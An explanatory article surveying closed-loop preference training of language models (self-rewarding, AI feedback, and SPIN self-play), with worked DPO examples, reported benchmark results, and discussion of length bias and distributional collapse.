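# Self-rewarding and self-play preference training in language models, and the risk of distributional collapse

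## What a closed preference loop is, and what counts as collapse

Closed-loop preference training fine-tunes a language model on its own answers, and the model also supplies some or all of the judgements about which answers are better. The updated model then writes and judges the next batch. Each cycle of generating, judging and training is called a round.

Researchers build such loops partly because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives two further reasons: human ability may cap what a reward model can learn from people, and a frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the language model. But such loops may cause distributional collapse, in which the model's output distribution narrows over successive rounds until few distinct responses remain likely. Most experiments run for only two to five rounds,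 so claims about a loop's long-run behaviour rest largely on theory.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model, also called a policy and written π(y|x), assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. These probabilities form its output distribution. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers normally train a model in stages: pretraining on a very large body of text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and then preference training.

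The raw material of preference training is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Most methods interpret these marks through the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden numerical reward r, and that the probability of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ is a logistic function of the difference:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

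Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change these probabilities.

In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the distribution it learned from, and without an anchor the policy can lose its diversity and put all its probability on single high-reward answers. The objective has an exact solution:

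π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, so the optimum only reweights what the reference model could already produce.

β controls how sharply it reweights responses. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 1. With β = 1, the optimum puts 73% on the better response, which matches the share of judges who would prefer it. With β = 0.1, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, the optimum puts 99.995% on it. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it pushes in the same direction, so a single round can turn a moderate preference into near-certainty even with human judges and no closed loop.

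Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced and the one most closed loops use, skips the separate reward model. They solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt and so the same Z, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference model:

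L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

Here y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one −11, so the rejected response starts out more likely. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the DPO loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After some training, the policy gives the chosen response −11 and the rejected one −14. The chosen response's log-probability has risen by 1, the rejected one's has fallen by 3, and the loss is −log σ(0.4), or 0.51. The loss would be the same at −13 and −16, where the chosen response is less likely than at the start, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios and does not determine where the rest of the probability goes.

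Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy favors the rejected response relative to the reference model. In the example, the weight on the step falls from 0.50 to 0.40 as the gap opens. If the two responses are identical, the increase and decrease cancel, so the pair has no effect on the model.

### Five sources, and degrees of closure

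In the original DPO recipe, the preference pairs come from a fixed dataset that people have labelled. A loop closes as the model supplies more of what is used to train it. How far it has closed depends on where five things come from: the prompts, the responses, the judgements, the seed data the model learns from before the first round, and the reference model.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, using a procedure near the open end of the spectrum. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked between four and nine model responses at a time. The prompts came from customers and the contractors. The model wrote the responses that people compared, so learning from its own output does not by itself make a loop closed. Two contractors gave the same verdict about 73% of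 the time.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a model's. A model criticised and revised its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. That model then wrote pairs of responses, and a feedback model picked the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these AI-labelled comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. In statistical terms, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), AI feedback replaces the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that a model does, and any bias in that proxy can distort what the policy learns.

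*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested replacing human preference labels with AI labels. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of the supervised baseline 71% of the time with AI labels and 73% with human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI labeller in that comparison was much larger than the policy. In another experiment, on helpful dialogue, the policy started from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as the model giving the rewards, and evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time. However, the weights of the model giving the rewards stayed fixed while the policy's changed during training.

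Self-rewarding training removes the separation between policy and judge, because the policy judges its own responses and each update also changes the judge. Self-play closes the loop differently. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called SPIN, which pits the model's responses against answers from a supervised dataset.

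| Method | Prompts | Responses | Judgements | Seed data | Reference or starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (Ouyang and colleagues) | Customers and contractors | The model, mostly its supervised version | Contractors' rankings, through a reward model | About 13,000 training prompts with human demonstrations | KL penalty towards the supervised model, which stays fixed |
| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | People and a language model | The model fine-tuned on revisions | A feedback model with 16 principles for harmlessness; people for helpfulness | Human helpfulness data, the principles, worked examples | Training starts from the model fine-tuned on revisions |
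| AI feedback (Lee and colleagues) | Existing datasets of posts and conversations | Existing pairs for the reward model; the policy during reinforcement learning | An off-the-shelf model; in one variant the policy's own starting checkpoint | Summarisation or instruction data | Training starts from the supervised model |
| Self-rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | A separate, fixed chat model | The model in training | The model in training | 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 evaluation examples | Each round starts from the previous round's model |
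| Self-play, SPIN (Chen and colleagues) | The supervised dataset | Chosen: the dataset. Rejected: the previous round's model | A fixed rule: the dataset answer always wins | The same supervised dataset | KL term towards the previous round's model |

None of these methods is closed in every column. Self-rewarding training is the most closed on judgements, but another model writes its prompts and people wrote most of its seed data. SPIN includes a dataset answer in every pair, so its judgements never depend on the model, but its reference model changes every round. A changing reference restrains the model less than it appears to, because the penalty applies only to the latest round's change and not to the total distance from the starting model. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that purely closed loops degrade but that no practical system needs one, and that nobody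 has established how little outside input is enough.

### The older result about unfiltered output

The fear of collapse in preference training came from a simpler setting, in which each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied this setting in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found, as *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) summarises it, that the tail of the original data, meaning its rare items, disappears over repeated generations.

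The mechanism is sampling error. If the current model gives a response a probability of 1%, a training set of 100 samples from that model will omit it 37% of the time. A new model that matches the observed frequencies then gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Every rare response faces this risk in every generation. At the extreme, the distribution converges to a single token, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines as total collapse.

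Whether a model collapses depends heavily on what happens to the original data. In the experiments of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another and concludes that a model can train only on synthetic data without collapsing if the sources upstream of it are stable.

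Preference training differs from all of this because a judge selects among the outputs. In the frequency-matching example, each response keeps the same probability on average from one generation to the next, and spread is lost by chance, so a larger sample slows the loss. A judge moves probability in a consistent direction, and a larger sample makes that direction more exact without slowing the movement. Selection can also remove errors, which copying cannot do. The rejected responses also carry information, and the KL term keeps the policy near a reference.

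So the model-collapse results do not directly show that closed preference loops collapse, or that they avoid collapse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, says that loops in which models train on their own outputs create the conditions for model collapse. That is right for loops that copy raw output, but the claim needs a separate argument for loops that select among outputs. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* left human filtering of generated data, as in RLHF, to future work.

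### Four events that share a name

Even the older literature uses "collapse" in different senses. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes at least eight definitions of model collapse in use and works with two of them, error that grows without limit and variance that shrinks to zero. *Position* (2025), a paper on these definitions, points out that researchers can disagree about whether the same results show collapse. Work on preference loops adds more meanings, four of which need to be distinguished.

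"Distributional collapse" refers to a loss of spread in the responses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls it diversity collapse and considers it especially damaging for reasoning tasks, where a model benefits from trying different approaches. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) examines a related case, in which rewards for self-consistency push a policy towards the answer it already gives most often. Training is meant to cause some narrowing, though. For example, Rafailov and colleagues write that a good model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Narrowing becomes a problem when it removes responses that were correct, useful, or as good as the ones that remain.

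A second change occurs within the preference pairs. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected responses grow more alike as self-rewarding training proceeds, which shrinks the DPO gradient towards zero. The paper describes this as the collapse of the training process, but strictly speaking it is a loss of training signal, so the model stops learning rather than learning to say only one thing.

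The judge can also go wrong, because when the same weights generate and evaluate, the errors of the two roles correlate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls the result a self-confirming loop. Rewards tied to the model's confidence give too much credit to confident mistakes, so training reinforces the errors the model is most confident in, even if no one is gaming the judge.

The last event is a fall in benchmark performance. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained models to write code with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that performance rose quickly before the models lost the ability to produce correct code. The paper tentatively attributes this loss to the policy narrowing around brittle patterns that happened to earn reward. The models were not judging their own outputs, so the same rise and fall in a self-rewarding run would not by itself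 show that self-judging was the cause.

These events can cause one another, but any one of them can occur alone. A judge that favors long answers may be badly wrong while the policy still produces varied long answers. Chosen and rejected responses can become equally good, and so hard to rank, while remaining varied. Spread can also shrink while scores hold steady. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 across five evaluation windows while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. The case is second-hand and concerns deployed agents, not preference training, so it shows only that this is possible. Still, it means that a stable benchmark score can't be taken as evidence that a distribution has kept its spread.

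### How researchers measure spread

Entropy is the most direct measure. It is the average of −log π(y|x) over the model's own responses, and it is zero when one response has all the probability. Four equally likely responses have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four rises to 97% and the others fall to 1% each, entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so researchers estimate entropy from samples or average the entropy of each next-token distribution. Both methods count different wordings as different outcomes, so a model that always gives the same opinion still has high entropy if it phrases that opinion in a thousand ways. Entropy over whole responses also tends to fall when responses get shorter, even if each word is as unpredictable as before.

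Measuring distinct n-grams takes less computation. The measure is the number of different n-word sequences in a sample of responses, divided by the total number of sequences. It detects stock phrases well, but it usually falls as texts get longer, because long texts reuse common phrases. This is a problem here because Lee and colleagues observed that policies trained on either human or AI feedback wrote longer responses than the supervised baseline. A before-and-after comparison that ignores length may therefore show a loss of diversity that is due only to longer responses. Like entropy, the ratio also does not detect when differently worded responses have the same meaning.

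To measure diversity of meaning, researchers pass each response through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, and average the similarity over all pairs of responses. High average similarity means low diversity. This measure misses differences that the embedding model ignores. For example, two proofs of one theorem by different methods may look nearly identical because they share a subject and vocabulary. The measure may also place two essays far apart when they differ only in tone.

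For problems with checkable answers, one measure tied to usefulness is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If, after training, it always solves the first problem but solves the second only one time in ten, its pass@1 rises to 55% and its pass@10 falls to about 83%. Reporting only pass@1 would make this look like plain improvement. However, pass@k counts ten copies of one solution the same as ten different solutions, and when a question has few possible answers, a large k rewards guessing. It also has no obvious counterpart for open-ended writing, where much preference training takes place.

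All four measures are usually computed on many responses to a single prompt, which can hide repetition across prompts. For example, when Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it answered most hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". *Beneath the Diff* (2026), which is about automated research systems that edit their own code, predicts that surface diversity will be largely unrelated to collapse, because a model can concentrate on a few kinds of edit without repeating its wording. The prediction comes from a conceptual model of code-editing loops, and applying it to preference training is an inference. If it does apply, counts of repeated words will miss the collapse that matters most, and researchers will have to classify responses by approach or content before counting them.

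## The case that a model can reward itself and improve

Supporters of self-rewarding training want to get past the limits of human judgement and a frozen reward model. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model better than people at most tasks would need better feedback than people can give, and a frozen reward model cannot learn to judge the new kinds of answer the policy starts to write.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" treats judging as one more instruction. When asked, the model scores an answer out of five, using the same weights it uses for any other request. Training on many tasks at once often helps a model with each of them, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at judging. It would then pick better training pairs, which would produce a better model.

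A model can improve by rewarding itself, without added knowledge, if it identifies good answers more reliably than it writes them. For example, if one in four of its answers is excellent and it can usually identify which one, training on its own choices will make excellent answers more common.

Some separate evidence suggests that judging and answering draw on shared skills. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on about four parts judging data to one part general data. The resulting model performed about as well on chat benchmarks as the developer's own instruction-tuned version. However, GPT-4o wrote many of the judgements in the training data, so the result supports the overlap in skills but not the claim that a model can teach itself.

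### One round, step by step

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters, on the 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and the 1,630 examples of judging. Both seed sets were drawn from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. Open Assistant contains human rankings of several answers to the same prompt but no written verdicts, so the researchers had a model write the verdicts and kept those whose scores agreed with the human ranking. They also removed some verdicts with a score of 4 because the model gave that score most often.

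The loop then ran as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. The model in training wrote four candidate responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each response three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The response with the highest average became the chosen one and the response with the lowest became the rejected one. If the two scores were equal, the researchers discarded the pair.
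5. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and the updated model wrote and scored the responses for the next round.

The judging prompt asks the model to score each response on an additive five-point scale. A response earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for being an expert answer that fits the question closely and contains nothing extraneous. The model writes a short justification before giving the total.

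The wording of this prompt affects how often the model's judgments match people's. Before any training on judging examples, the model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as people 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with an earlier prompt that described five levels of quality as a multiple choice. Later work, including *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, has reused the additive version.

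As an example, suppose the prompt asks how to keep basil alive indoors over the winter. The scores here are invented:

| Response | Three scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general advice about light and water | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | None |
| B: one sentence about putting the pot near a window | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | Rejected |
| C: a full routine for light, watering and pruning | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | Chosen |
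| D: the same routine in half the words | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | None |

DPO makes C more likely relative to B. D is nearly as good as C, but it isn't used in training. If the judge had given C a 4 and D a 5 on the third reading, D would have been the chosen response. The gap between C and B is much larger than this noise, so pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses gives a fairly reliable pair even when the judge is inconsistent. But it also selects strongly for any other difference between them, including length in this case, because C is longer than B as well as better.

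The first batch contained 3,964 preference pairs and the second 6,942. Yuan and colleagues count the supervised model as the first of their three iterations, so the self-rewarding loop ran for two rounds.

Two further experiments show that the seed judging examples and the rejected responses both matter. When the researchers left out the seed judging examples, the model often failed to follow the scoring format and most of its scores converged to 4. This left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, and the resulting models improved much less. In the other experiment, they dropped the rejected responses and fine-tuned the model on 11,254 answers that it had given a perfect score. That model did no better than the supervised baseline, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 30%.

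An outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, also played a small part in deciding when to stop each DPO round. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used Claude 2 to compare each checkpoint's answers with those of the previous one on 253 prompts.

### What two rounds achieved

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Yuan and colleagues also measured how often the model, acting as judge, ordered pairs of held-out answers the same way people had, and they ran standard benchmarks.

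| Measure | Supervised model | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mean answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
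| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 69.34% | 69.31% | 69.37% |

The win rate doubled in two rounds. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the final model beat the supervised baseline on 62.5% of prompts and lost on 9.8%. The authors also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and their preference for the self-rewarding models grew similarly.

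The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. The supervised baseline without judging examples agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding the seed judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding raised it by another 3. If each of the 541 held-out examples is one rated answer, the test covers about 500 pairs, and a gain of 3 points means about 15 more pairs in the right order. The correlation between the judge's scores and human rankings also rose, from 0.279 to 0.349, so *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is too strong in saying that the judge in this method remains static. But the improvement is small, and two rounds are too few to show whether it would continue.

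The agreement figures also come from answers that people wrote. In the loop, the judge ranks four responses from the same model to the same prompt, which are likely to be closer in quality and so harder to tell apart.

The score on MT-Bench questions about mathematics, code and reasoning rose by only 0.34 points out of 10. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to seed prompts that contain little reasoning. They also write that the method seems mainly to help models make better use of knowledge they already have. This fits the KL-regularised objective, whose optimum only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce.

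Scores fell between the supervised model and the final one on seven of the nine standard benchmarks, mostly by 2 to 6 points. The authors describe performance as roughly maintained and note that several of these tests score the probabilities the model gives to fixed options instead of what it writes. Ouyang and colleagues saw similar falls when they trained InstructGPT with human feedback, so the closed loop is not necessarily the cause.

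None of these numbers measures how varied the responses are, and the authors did not report entropy, distinct n-grams or any other measure of diversity for the three models. A plot in the appendices maps the seed data and the first round's training data by similarity, and the generated responses overlap well with the human-written ones. The plot covers only one batch, so it cannot show whether the next batch was less varied. The authors call their results preliminary, note that they tested a single setting, and expect the improvement to saturate in realistic conditions.

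### How much of the gain is length

The largest change in the table is in answer length, which more than doubled. Yuan and colleagues give no unit, but it is almost certainly characters. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval average 363 words, and *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives their average length as about 2,000 on the benchmark's length count. That is about 5.5 units per word, which fits characters and is far too many for tokens. At that ratio, the average answer grew from about 200 words to about 460.

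Judges tend to prefer longer answers, whether the judge is GPT-4, a person or the self-rewarding model itself. The model could therefore raise its win rate by writing longer answers that are no better. The authors' blind comparisons do not rule this out, because the authors may also have preferred longer answers.

Ordinary DPO training suggests how large the effect is. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* compared win rates on AlpacaEval and on a version whose reference answers match the model's in length. For two sizes of one model, DPO raised win rates by 4.73 and 6.47 points on the original benchmark but by 3.20 and 5.10 points on the matched version, so between a fifth and a third of the apparent gain came from length.

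Models judged by a separate reward model can also develop overly long answers. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* describes a loop in which such a model chose the preference pairs. By the third round, answers averaged 5,600 characters and contained meaningless repetition. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if length gave it no advantage, was only 12%, far below the raw rate. Repeated selection by any judge that favors longer answers can produce this result.

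The best test of self-rewarding would hold response length steady and see whether the gains remain. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which mainly concerns training the judge as well as the policy, includes such a run as a baseline. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers changed the preference pairs so that the chosen response was the shortest of those scored near the top and the rejected response was the longest of those scored near the bottom. Over four rounds of self-rewarding, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.47% to 35.49%, while average length rose only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters.

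That is the clearest evidence that self-rewarding improves something other than length. The length correction is imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that just asking one model for shorter or longer answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. But a rise of 10 points at nearly constant length is hard to explain by this flaw. The fourth round added only 0.6 points, after 4.5 in the third, which may be an early sign of the saturation that Yuan and colleagues expected. And since GPT-4 judged the results, some of the gain could still come from other features of style that language models rate highly.

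### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

When a model writes a score out of five for each response, many responses get the same score. Garg and colleagues instead ask the model whether a response is suitable and use the probability it gives to the word "Yes". They tested both approaches on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the "Yes" probability picked the better response 69% of the time and the five-point score 32%, which is below chance largely because the model often gave both responses the same score. Their training experiment used a single batch of pairs, so it does not test whether the signal remains useful over several rounds.

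Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, do without a judging prompt altogether. Their method, DICE, takes the reward formula from the derivation of DPO and applies it after training, when the policy and the reference model together define a reward for any response:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The β log Z term again cancels between responses to the same prompt. The reward is high when preference training has made a response more likely.

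Suppose β is 0.1 and response A has a log-probability of −46 under the reference model and −40 under the trained one. Its reward is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Response B's log-probability rises from −36 to −35, so its reward is 0.1. A gets the higher reward even though the trained model is still more likely to write B. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a different kind of self-reward, which scores a response by its likelihood under the model and would therefore rank B higher.

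Each round of DICE samples 16 responses per prompt, pairs the highest-reward response with the lowest, and trains on the pairs with DPO. The new model and its predecessor then define the next round's reward. The loop needs a model already trained with DPO on outside preference data, because without that first stage there is no reward to extract. DICE also mixes in pairs from the original dataset, and in tests with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, a half-and-half mixture worked best.

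After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr and from 18.20% to 27.55% for a version of Llama 3 8B. The researchers also tried a prompted judge in the style of Yuan and colleagues, without special training in judging. With that judge, Zephyr reached 15.36% after the first round but fell to 14.14% after the second, and Llama 3 reached 21.80% after two rounds.

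The difference may be partly because the implicit reward is well suited to the model's own responses. On 500 pairs of these responses, it agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for another trained on 555,000 preference pairs. This is the strongest direct evidence that a model can judge its own output better than a frozen outside judge, although larger reward models do better across a wider range of tasks.

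Even so, most of the gain depends on controlling length. Without a correction, the chosen response in the first batch was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) suggests this happens because the implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on the data used for DPO, but substantially on responses that the trained policy writes. To reduce the length gap, Chen, Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty for each character and adjust it until chosen and rejected responses have about the same average length. In a one-round test on Zephyr using only generated data, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.69% before training to 18.88% with the penalty, but only to 13.32% without it. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.40%.

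The researchers saw no improvement beyond three rounds. They warn that training can break down entirely if the first stage of DPO produces a poor implicit reward.

### Agreement among samples

When problems have a single correct answer, the training signal can instead come from agreement among the model's own solutions. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) has the model solve the same problem several times and counts how often each final answer appears. A solution with the most common answer becomes the chosen response, and a solution with the least common answer becomes the rejected one. This relies on the model making different mistakes each time, so that a wrong answer is rarely the most common, and training will reinforce any mistake the model makes every time.

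Suppose five of eight solutions give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The method pairs a solution ending in 12 with the one ending in 9 and marks the first as preferred. It drops problems where the top answer gets too few votes, initially fewer than half, and gives more weight to pairs with a wider vote margin.

Two rounds of training raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K from 41.17% to 63.91%. The same procedure reached 64.29% when given the correct answers, so relying on agreement worked almost as well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 5.26 points. The researchers built the agreement-based training pairs without reference answers, but they used a labelled development set to choose thresholds and checkpoints.

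The second round raised the accuracy of a single answer from 61.03% to 63.91%, but the accuracy of a vote among eight answers went from 71.49% to 71.11%. The model was getting better at giving its majority answer on the first try, but that answer was correct no more often. Prasad and colleagues also found that the solutions agreed more after each round. This made rejected responses harder to find, so they had to draw eight extra samples at a higher temperature, a setting that makes output more random.

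### Judging one step at a time

Another option for long solutions is to judge the reasoning step by step. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* that scores for whole mathematical solutions are too unreliable to train on. In their tests, GPT-4o agreed with people at a rate of 0.32 when scoring full solutions and 0.88 when comparing two possible next steps.

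The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them. It adds the candidate with the most wins to the solution and continues from there. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair with the same preceding steps, so DPO acts on the one step where they differ. If all the candidates tie, the procedure goes back a step.

The judge's initial training relied heavily on outside help. The researchers trained a model on PRM800K, a dataset of labelled reasoning steps, and used it to find pairs of better and worse steps. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote verdicts on these pairs, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the first model's ranking.

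"Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models" reports three DPO rounds on Qwen2.5-Math models. The 72-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. With ordinary self-rewarding, which scores whole solutions rather than individual steps, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.7% after one round, then fell to 55.8% by the third.

These averages are less reliable than they look because two of the six benchmarks are very small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so a single problem changes the score by about 3.3 percentage points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. About four-fifths of the step-by-step method's gain comes from solving three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems. The fall under ordinary self-rewarding comes from solving one fewer AIME problem and two fewer AMC problems, while the average of the other four benchmarks rose slightly. The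 results favour step-by-step judging, but they do not establish that ordinary self-rewarding makes a model worse at mathematics.

These runs also provide little evidence that the judge improves along with the policy. The 72B model's accuracy as a judge of steps was 95.6% both after supervised training and after the third round. It had little room to improve, so the test does not refute the idea that a judge can improve with the policy either. The runs do show that a policy can keep improving for three rounds while its judge stays about equally accurate.

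The form of the solutions also changed, in a way that would not be visible from accuracy scores alone. On MATH, the 72B model went from 8.4 steps per solution to 5.5, but the average step became 58% longer, so total length barely changed. Zhang and colleagues link this shift partly to the judge's preferences.

### Small judges and remaining outside inputs

A more recent result suggests that a self-judge need not be very capable. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on open-ended questions, including medical and scientific ones. When this small model judged itself, it performed nearly as well after training as when a much larger model, such as Qwen3-30B, was the judge. The experiment did not compare successive rounds of training, so it does not show how long a self-judge remains good enough.

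The small model may be a good judge of its own answers, or the training may not depend much on how good the judge is. The second possibility is a concern. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists several rewards that researchers have used in place of correct answers, including majority votes, entropy and random rewards. If a random reward can raise a benchmark score, a higher score does not show that the model's judgements were informative. A self-rewarding experiment needs a comparison with shuffled or random preferences to distinguish these two possibilities.

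Recent surveys are cautious about the method. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a self-contained loop can compound its gains over several cycles, but the quality of the model's own filter is a critical bottleneck. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that many of these methods remove human preference labels but keep initial supervised training, human-written prompts or a human-designed judging format. The five-point prompt, for example, reserves its fourth point for answers that read as if an AI assistant wrote them, so its designers had settled part of the model's style before the first round.

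## The case for self-play, and what its equilibrium looks like

Self-play is best known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a language model that plays against itself needs another way to pick the winner, because no rule determines which of two answers to a question is better.

SPIN takes the preferred response in each training pair from a dataset, and aims to reproduce the dataset's whole range of answers. Nash methods choose the preferred response with a preference model, which estimates how often a judge would prefer one response to another. They look for a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. That policy may produce a range of responses or a single one, depending on the preferences.

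### SPIN: matching a dataset

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as a game between two versions of one model. The version in training learns to distinguish the dataset's answers from those generated by its opponent, the model from the previous round. It then becomes the opponent for the next round.

The whole round comes down to one loss, which has the same form as DPO's:

L = E[ −log σ( λ · [ log(p(y|x)/p_t(y|x)) − log(p(y′|x)/p_t(y′|x)) ] ) ]

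Here y is the dataset's answer, y′ is the opponent's, p_t is the previous round's model, and λ plays the part of β.

To see where this leads, take two responses u and v, one from the dataset and one from the opponent. The odds that u is the dataset's answer are p_data(u)·p_t(v) to p_data(v)·p_t(u). The loss is lowest when the log-ratios in the formula reproduce these odds, which means that λ·log(p/p_t) must equal log(p_data/p_t) up to a constant. Solving for p gives the ideal next model:

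p_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) · ( p_data(y|x) / p_t(y|x) )^(1/λ)

If the model already matches the data, the ratio is 1 for every response and the update changes nothing. Otherwise, the update raises the probability of responses the model writes too rarely and lowers the probability of those it writes too often.

Suppose the dataset's distribution gives three responses 50%, 30% and 20%, while the model gives them 90%, 8% and 2%. With λ = 2, one exact update changes the model's probabilities to about 75%, 17% and 7%, and a second changes them to 64%, 24% and 12%. The model's distribution gets wider because the target is the dataset's full distribution, not the best answer in it.

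Chen and colleagues conclude that self-play naturally converges to the data distribution. The formula supports this only when λ is above one half. Each exact update multiplies the gap in log-probability between the model and the data by 1 − 1/λ. A λ of 2 therefore halves the gap, while a λ of 0.4 overshoots and leaves a gap 1.5 times as large in the opposite direction. Real training usually stops short of the exact update, which reduces this risk.

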